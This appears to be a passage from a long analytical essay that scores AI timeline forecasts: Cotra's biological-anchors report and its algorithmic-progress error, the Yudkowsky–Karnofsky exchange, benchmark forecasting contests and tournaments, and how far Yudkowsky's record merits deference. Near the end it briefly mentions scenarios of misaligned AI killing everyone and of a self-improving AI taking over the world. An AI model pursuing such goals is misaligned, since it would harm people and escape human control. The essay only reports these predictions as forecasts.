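Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. A similar trend in software for mathematical optimisation had a halving time of 13 months. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of, from 2013, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

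She then lengthened these times to two or three years, because researchers had worked directly on the narrow tasks in the studies, whereas nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model when none existed. This adjustment was reasonable, but a larger bias had already made the times too long. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, and most of the simple improvements had already been made. Alexander cites later research which found that algorithms improve up to ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and the most advanced AI systems work on hard tasks.

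Hernandez and Brown's halving time amounts to progress of 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment to their figure accounts for about a third of the gap between her 30% and the measured 200%. The other two thirds is the gap between their figure and the measured one, so her estimate would have been much too low even if she had used their figure unchanged.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", had spent less time on them than on any other main component, and expected many readers to change her numbers. She deserves credit as a researcher for this candour, which makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't improve the forecast's score because she didn't widen her probabilities to match. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model treated the rate of algorithmic progress as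 a fixed number when it should have been a range. He also guessed that progress would be faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data.

### How far the error moves the date

Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a trillionfold increase in effective compute. The time needed to cover it is:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

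| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for after 2025, with algorithms improving 30% a year | 2.4 times | 31 | 2051 |
| The same, but algorithms improve 68% a year, as in Hernandez and Brown's study | 3.1 times | 24 | 2044 |
| The same, but algorithms improve 200% a year | 5.6 times | 16 | 2036 |
| All rates as measured | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

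This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model, since it leaves out the early surge in spending and the limits on each trend. It nearly reproduces her median partly by luck. But it shows that an error in a rate that compounds for decades can change the date more than a large error elsewhere. If the compute requirement were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date in the first row would move by about eight years, while correcting the algorithmic rate moves it by fifteen. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, it gave 2030. That date is earlier partly because the model allows for AI speeding up AI research.

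Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if the correction also removes her limit on total algorithmic progress. For the medium horizon, she assumed that better algorithms could cut the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. At 200% a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years, and any further progress would have to come from cheaper chips and higher spending. With the limit in place, the calculation gives 2053 whether algorithms improve at 30% or 200% a year. She had underestimated both how fast algorithms would improve and how much they could improve in total.

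By the same calculation, a modeller who used Hobbhahn's range and gave a one-in-four chance to progress of 200% a year, with no limit, would have had to put about a quarter of the probability on 2036 or earlier. Cotra's model put less than 10% of its probability on dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* moves from his imagined exchange with Moravec to an imagined conversation with Open Philanthropy about Cotra's report. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. Ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast, and averaging several estimates does not help if they are all estimates of the wrong thing.

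Yudkowsky calls biology-inspired forecasting a trick that never works, and his sharpest example is electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy differently. He says they will use computation just as differently, and that a forecast based on computation seems more convincing only because we know less about how they use it.

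Yudkowsky also mentions Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. A 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits the rule, and he suspected that Cotra's adjustable numbers, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had let her reach a comfortable answer. The way she set that rate gives his suspicion limited support. She had only two systematic studies to work from, so she was not choosing freely, but she described "massive room for judgment" in how to adjust them, and her adjustment moved the date later.

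These arguments reflect Yudkowsky's general view that people can foresee that some things will happen eventually, but hardly ever when. In his view, anyone who claims that a new feature of the far future is predictable has "a significant burden of prior skepticism to overcome". He advises people to plan for at most two years' warning.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments was nearly right. He identified the input that later proved wrong, the report's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, and correctly argued that it was too low. He tested the rate against history and found that it implied absurd results. For example, it implied that programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's professional-level Go program, by using 8 to 16 times as much compute. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, they would have needed about 59,000 times as much, given the ten years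 of progress before AlphaGo.

He was less accurate about whether existing methods would keep working. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with networks of the same general type. But they also added new kinds of training and let the models compute for longer before answering, so they did not test exactly what he described.

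Alexander and a 2026 rejoinder on the forum LessWrong disagree about whether those additions vindicate Yudkowsky. Alexander understood him to be predicting a change as large as the invention of the aeroplane, and sees nothing comparable so far. The rejoinder counts letting models compute for longer when answering as the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky's wording supports the rejoinder. He wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would overturn Cotra's calculation if it made the computation required halve more often than every two years. By Alexander's figures, algorithmic improvements alone halved it every seven or eight months, about three times as fast.

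### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he wrote that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the model describes, and that data or training methods might limit them more than compute would. He still thought the report could show which probabilities were hard to defend.

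| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

On the report's projections, developers could afford training runs by 2060 that seem absurdly large even for long-horizon tasks, and they would have had 40 years to remove other obstacles. Someone who gives transformative AI less than a 25% chance of arriving by then has to explain what would hold it back. Karnofsky would normally have put the chance by 2060 at 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought claims of this kind carry a burden of proof.

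In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky applied the same idea to Yudkowsky's essay. Cotra had argued that once the brute-force route becomes affordable, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one, so that date is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives. This argument does not assume that deep learning will win. A better method would only make the arrival earlier, which answers the complaint that she ignored new methods. Yudkowsky also doubted that the brute-force route would work at all, and the argument does not address that doubt. Karnofsky thought that something close to GPT's architecture probably would work. He accepted that people could disagree about this, but said that most of Yudkowsky's essay was about other things.

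He answered the electricity example by saying that computation has a better record as a yardstick. If AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had begun to see and to recognise speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, he would have been interested in power use too. He was also unimpressed by Platt's law, because his own median was 40 years away and some people who used the report had medians under 15 years.

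The bounding defence reduces how much credit a forecaster can get if AI arrives early, because someone who offers only an upper limit can't be wrong in that case. But in passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra discusses reasons her probabilities might be too low or too high, and concludes that readers should take them as "a rough central estimate". An evaluator should therefore score her 8% for 2030 as a forecast rather than a limit.

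Karnofsky's own ranges could also prove wrong, because he had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. Kokotajlo replied that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by then, with transformative AI to follow within five years. He saw several routes to such AI, and thought that all of them would have to fail for him to be wrong. Karnofsky answered that people could also have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990. This was a fair way to test the form of the argument, but Kokotajlo could point to neural networks approaching the size of the brain, which nobody had in 1990.

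### Splitting the credit

Alexander concludes that Cotra got the hard, strange parts right and one ordinary number wrong. According to the LessWrong rejoinder, the purpose of a forecast is to give an answer, and hers was bad while Yudkowsky's was much better. It compares her method to the rough estimates physicists make by multiplying guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, care with the other four is wasted.

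The rejoinder's main evidence for such a disconnection is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematodes. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out. Given the weights, he is right about the median. When the anchors are ordered by size, the halfway point of the total weight falls in the medium-horizon anchor, with or without the lifetime and evolution anchors. A reader may still trust the remaining estimates less because the same author thought nematodes were relevant. And if the median depends almost entirely on the medium-horizon anchor, the range of anchors supports it less than it seems to.

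The model's structure deserves credit for the predictions that set it apart from its rivals. Cotra treated AI progress as the growth of a single quantity, effective compute, and expected it to stay smooth. Many people in 2020 thought that making networks larger would soon stop improving them, and they should lose credit relative to her. The structure deserves no credit for the date, however, because the date depends on the inputs. Kokotajlo recalls changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. When a critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he could not be certain.

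Later modellers have kept the report's structure without its biological anchors. AI Futures Project still calculates when effective compute will reach a required level, but it bases that level on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. This suggests that the compute accounting was the most useful part of the report. A successful forecast from the newer model would therefore not show that the biological anchors were right.

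We don't yet know whether the report's forecast was right. Alexander calls it wrong because most informed people now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but those expectations are also forecasts. Cotra gave transformative AI by 2030 a probability of 8% in the 2020 report and 15% in 2022. If it arrives by then, her 2022 forecast will do better by 0.9 bits on a logarithmic score; otherwise, the 2020 report will do better by 0.1 bits.

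Yudkowsky's credit is harder to calculate because he gave no distribution. He first called Cotra's estimate both irrelevant and too late. After his imagined opponent objected that an irrelevant number can't be wrong in a known direction, he separated the two claims and based the second on his own view of AI, and that claim can earn credit even without a date. If he thought a median of 2050 was too late, he must have given AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving by then, while the report gave transformative AI 47%. If the two are treated as the same event, its arrival before 2050 would earn him at least 0.09 bits more than the report, and at most 1.09 bits more if he had been certain.

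To claim more credit, Yudkowsky would have needed to commit to an earlier date. Alexander's 2022 review found few numbers in his writing apart from a half-serious, even-odds bet with Caplan about 2030. If that bet counted as a 50% forecast of transformative AI by 2030, he would score 2.6 bits more than the report if it arrived by then and 0.9 bits less if it did not. People who say that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong are giving him the larger gain without having held him to a forecast that risked the loss.

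## How accurate surveys and forecasting tournaments have been

Yudkowsky's record is hard to score because he gave so few numbers. Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers ask many people the same questions and record their answers before the outcomes are known. Nobody can yet grade forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, so the results come mostly from forecasts of test scores, sales figures and other things that became known within a few years.

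An older approach was to collect published predictions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and newer predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. These findings are a reason to doubt that expertise had helped anyone choose a date, but they don't show whether the predictions for later years were too early or too late.

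### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when human-level AI would arrive, and the median answer was 2056. AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a top-forty hit. For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try.

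In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded the 32 tasks in February 2023, shortly before the release of GPT-4. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them, while the researchers' probabilities added up to about nine. The true number is uncertain because laboratories don't publish everything they can do, and Levermore's 90% range was 7 to 15. The researchers would have expected slightly too much progress if the true number was 7, and far too little if it was 15.

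The researchers' Brier score was 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. They expected progress to be slower than it was in writing and programming, and faster than it was in games and robotics.

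One reader said that the researchers' score of 0.19 barely beat chance, because random guessing scores 0.25. Another replied that 0.25 is the score for always saying 50%, and that random guessing does worse. The first reader accepted the correction. The table adds two comparisons, calculated from Levermore's count of ten successes in 32.

| Way of answering | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100%, by the toss of a coin | 0.50 |
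| 10%, 50% or 90%, chosen at random | 0.36 |
| Any number from 0% to 100%, chosen at random | 0.33 |
| 10% for every task | 0.26 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 31% for every task, the share that AI achieved | 0.21 |
| The researchers' forecasts | 0.19 |

The researchers easily beat random answers, but they only narrowly beat a hypothetical forecaster who knew how many tasks AI would achieve but not which ones. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew that number in 2016. Levermore's method also put the researchers at a disadvantage. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored the forecast as 10%, although they must have thought the chance after five and a half years was higher.

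The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, but a median probability of only 27.5% when asked how likely this was within ten years. Levermore scored only the questions that asked for a date, because the earliest date in the questions that asked for a probability was 2026. Scoring the probability answers would mean grading a more cautious forecast of the same event.

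### The surprise on MATH and MMLU

The strongest evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress comes from two benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH consists of competition math problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, launched a forecasting contest on these and two other benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, divided among the years.

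Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but can't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that restriction. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

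Steinhardt's own forecast would have been no more accurate. When the contest began, he was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, because the best system at the time scored 6.9%. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do.

The MATH result also depended on a coincidence of timing. Google announced Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, on the day the forecasts came due, and it raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasters still deserve to lose credit, because they had given almost no probability to a jump that happened within a year.

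Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly lower than he had expected. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile, slightly higher than he had expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods would give about 74.2%.

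*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the contest as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. This describes the first year better than the second. After one large surprise, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd corrected their forecasts and no longer consistently underestimated progress.

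### The 2022 tournament on AI and other global risks

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a much broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published a report on them that September.

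Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group assigned to results AI later achieved. The last column shows the credit calculated from those probabilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Credit of experts over superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
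| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups thought these outcomes unlikely, and the superforecasters gave each one a lower probability than the experts did. The experts' probability for the Olympiad outcome was close to the 8% Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky.

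The last column adds up to about 6 bits, or odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That is far too high, because all four outcomes reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they are not independent. Counting the four as one result of average size gives 1.5 bits, or a little under 3 to 1. The right odds are probably much closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

### Experts and superforecasters on the other questions

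The experts' advantage disappears when all the resolved questions are counted together. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters but only matched them overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. They expected faster change than the superforecasters did on AI and on two climate technologies, but both climate technologies progressed more slowly than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide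 directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to expect their own subject to advance quickly. In a fast-moving field, that tendency makes forecasts more accurate even if the specialist knows nothing that an outsider doesn't. To separate it from real knowledge, a scorer would have to check whether the experts also gave accurate forecasts on AI questions where progress turned out to be disappointing.

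Some of the experts' advantage may have come from better information. Minerva's result on MATH came out near the end of the tournament's first round, and in that round the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% by 2024. Steinhardt attributes this low forecast to their failure to predict Minerva. He allows that some of them may have run out of time, but he still takes the forecasts as a sign of poor intuitions. He also says the experts may have done better only because they knew of the result in time. Access to unpublished results can matter too. One participant said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

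Steinhardt had ranked the two groups in 2023, before the tournament's benchmark questions resolved. He used the newer Metaculus forecast to estimate the chance that the 2024 results would exceed the scores that each group had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The estimates were about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and about 15% and 30% for the experts. He therefore ranked the experts higher, and they did prove more accurate on both benchmarks.

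Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, and their typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

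More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he has, and lose about 0.1 if he hasn't.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held in April and May 2026. Participants forecast the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Superforecasters thought it would reach eight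 hours by 2028, and experts by 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, though from a lower starting point.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely made better forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group had unusually short timelines.

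| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

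Two of the median forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The median for Cybench was the furthest off, at 20 points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected AI companies not to publicize high scores, because an AI system that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. The OSWorld median looked more accurate when Epoch AI first published its review with a result of 66.3%, but it was nearly 13 points below the corrected score.

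OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. This made the FrontierMath question easier for anyone who answered afterward, because they had a much smaller increase left to predict.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group with longer timelines did better by a margin too small to mean much. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to trust one group over the other. Epoch AI explains that people with long timelines can still expect fast progress on benchmarks if they think benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing human work.

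The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made larger errors. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey round held in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

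A reader of that report objected that the test set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models, with one solution each, had already solved three of those, so only two were new to AI. The objection has some force, because a model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that some model does so by luck grows with the number of models tested. Still, the experts' forecast was for the following year, and AI had scored more than twice the forecast before that year began.

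Benjamin Todd published the most recent scoring of these forecasts in late October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a member of the panel, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but he puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

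The AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and they were right. A panel chosen for its expertise answered at least half a year later, with more information and a later deadline, but its forecast was too low. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but the contrast suggests that forecasters vary too much to share one bias.

The panel's expectations for the 80% time horizon were also too low. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected the longest horizon achieved by the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast six hours and thinks that is on track. Ajeya Cotra reports a similar miss in her own forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through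 2026* (2026). She had finished third among the AI Digest's 421 respondents, but her January 2026 forecast for the 50% time horizon looked clearly too low by early March.

The most striking error may be about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, he will lose credit to anyone who gave a higher probability. The researchers' median alone isn't enough to calculate how much credit they would lose.

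### Revenue, compute and effects on society

Results outside the benchmarks are much more mixed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus with 111 questions about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. On Metaculus's log scale, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions on the site that asked for a number or date, so it did better than chance but far worse than usual. About 70% of its forecasts scored above zero.

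Prieto tested for bias by finding where each true value fell in the crowd's distribution. If forecasters have no bias, results should fall below their 10th percentile about a tenth of the time, below their 50th half of the time, and so on. For all the questions together, the results fitted this pattern. The questions about each subject taken separately did not:

- The crowd underestimated scores on benchmarks.
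- It overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers.
- It slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to miss by a lot, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto doubts that all of these measures track AI. Some of the compute questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends on conference deadlines. His findings show that forecasters can be too optimistic, but are weaker evidence that AI progress fell short of their expectations. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

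Since then, the clearest economic error has been in the opposite direction, an underestimate of revenue. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic already had about $6.4 billion. If the respondents just multiplied the figure they were given, a correct one would have raised their forecast to about $22 billion and removed nearly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, when many had expected it to double or triple.

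The superforecasters on the institute's panel again forecast too low. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

Forecasts of AI's everyday effects have been more accurate. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. But the AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

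The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for an increase in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could be resolved. Because OpenAI decides its own ratings, these questions partly test how well forecasters predict the company's policies.

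### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Todd's title says that almost everyone underestimated recent progress. He is largely right about the tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge that people argue about most, but the wider record doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate progress.

| What people forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and language benchmarks | Mostly too low since 2022; Steinhardt was slightly too high on MATH in 2023 |
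| Software and computer-use benchmarks in 2025 | Too high on SWE-bench Verified, too low on OSWorld and Cybench |
| Games, robotics and resistance to altered images | Too high |
| Revenue of AI companies | Far too low in 2025 and 2026 |
| Use of AI at work | Somewhat too low |
| Compute and number of papers, 2019 to 2023 | Too high |
| Public concern | Too high |
| GDP and employment | About right so far |

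Todd makes an exception for the leaders of AI companies, who he says were a little too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. A July 2021 analysis that Prieto mentions found weak signs that Metaculus forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. Someone summarizing the evidence then might have warned against hype.

The errors on benchmarks are partly understandable. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small scores. When a score grows at a constant percentage rate, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months may therefore reach 32% after another 18 months, while a forecaster who adds two points every six months would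 expect 10%. This mistake matters most on new benchmarks, because their designers choose problems that current systems can hardly solve.

A record score can also only go up, so any large error in a forecast near the current record must be an underestimate. This makes large underestimates more common than large overestimates, but it doesn't excuse a biased forecast, since a good median should still turn out too high about half the time.

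The studies overlap as well, so they provide less evidence of underestimation than the same number of independent studies would. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included forecasts of MATH and MMLU results, and much of the error in each came from the same improvement in language models. Todd is scoring forecasts from the institute's own panel. The benchmark results since 2021 may amount to two large surprises, one when language models learned to solve mathematical problems and another when progress sped up after 2024.

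The panel's results also need careful reading because some questions ask members to predict what the panel will later believe. Its dates for AGI come from such a question. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, readers pointed out that the institute had misdescribed the answers to one such question, and it corrected the report.

Raising every AI forecast by a fixed amount would be a mistake. It would have made the forecasts of the 2022 superforecasters and the 2025 expert panel more accurate, but it would have made Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for MATH, the AI Digest's median for SWE-bench Verified, and most of the Metaculus crowd's forecasts about compute less accurate.

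## How far a person's record should raise trust in their next forecast

Surveys and tournaments compare large groups, but people who appeal to a record usually mean one person's, and in AI safety that has often been Yudkowsky's. In April 2022 he published an essay saying that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". The essay alarmed many readers although it offered few arguments, so much of its effect must have come from their trust in him.

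### Garfinkel's case against special deference

The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky had not earned this trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk from AI no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Deferring here means moving your own probability towards someone else's because they hold it.

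Garfinkel's main examples come from three periods. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that needs little computing power, improves itself, and soon takes over the world.

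Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He noted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999, and gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the post. In a follow-up comment, Garfinkel said he had read many old papers and mailing lists and used the examples that came to mind first. He conceded that the post did too little to support its conclusion about deference, but stood by the narrower claim that Yudkowsky's record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

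A list of misses like this proves less if a critic could easily write one about a reliable forecaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a determined critic could find three equally bad misses in the work of 90% of unreliable forecasters and 60% of reliable ones. Finding them would multiply the odds that a forecaster is unreliable by only 1.5. A list of somebody's best calls, compiled in the same way, is weak evidence of reliability for the same reason.

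The 2001 forecast is the easiest of the three to score. Yudkowsky gave no probability and called the dates only a guess that depended on funding. If he meant 2005 to 2020 as a 70% interval, he gave at most a 30% chance to 2020 passing without such an AI. Someone who had given that outcome 90% would now be at least 1.6 bits ahead of him. If he meant a 90% interval, the lead would be at least 3.2 bits.

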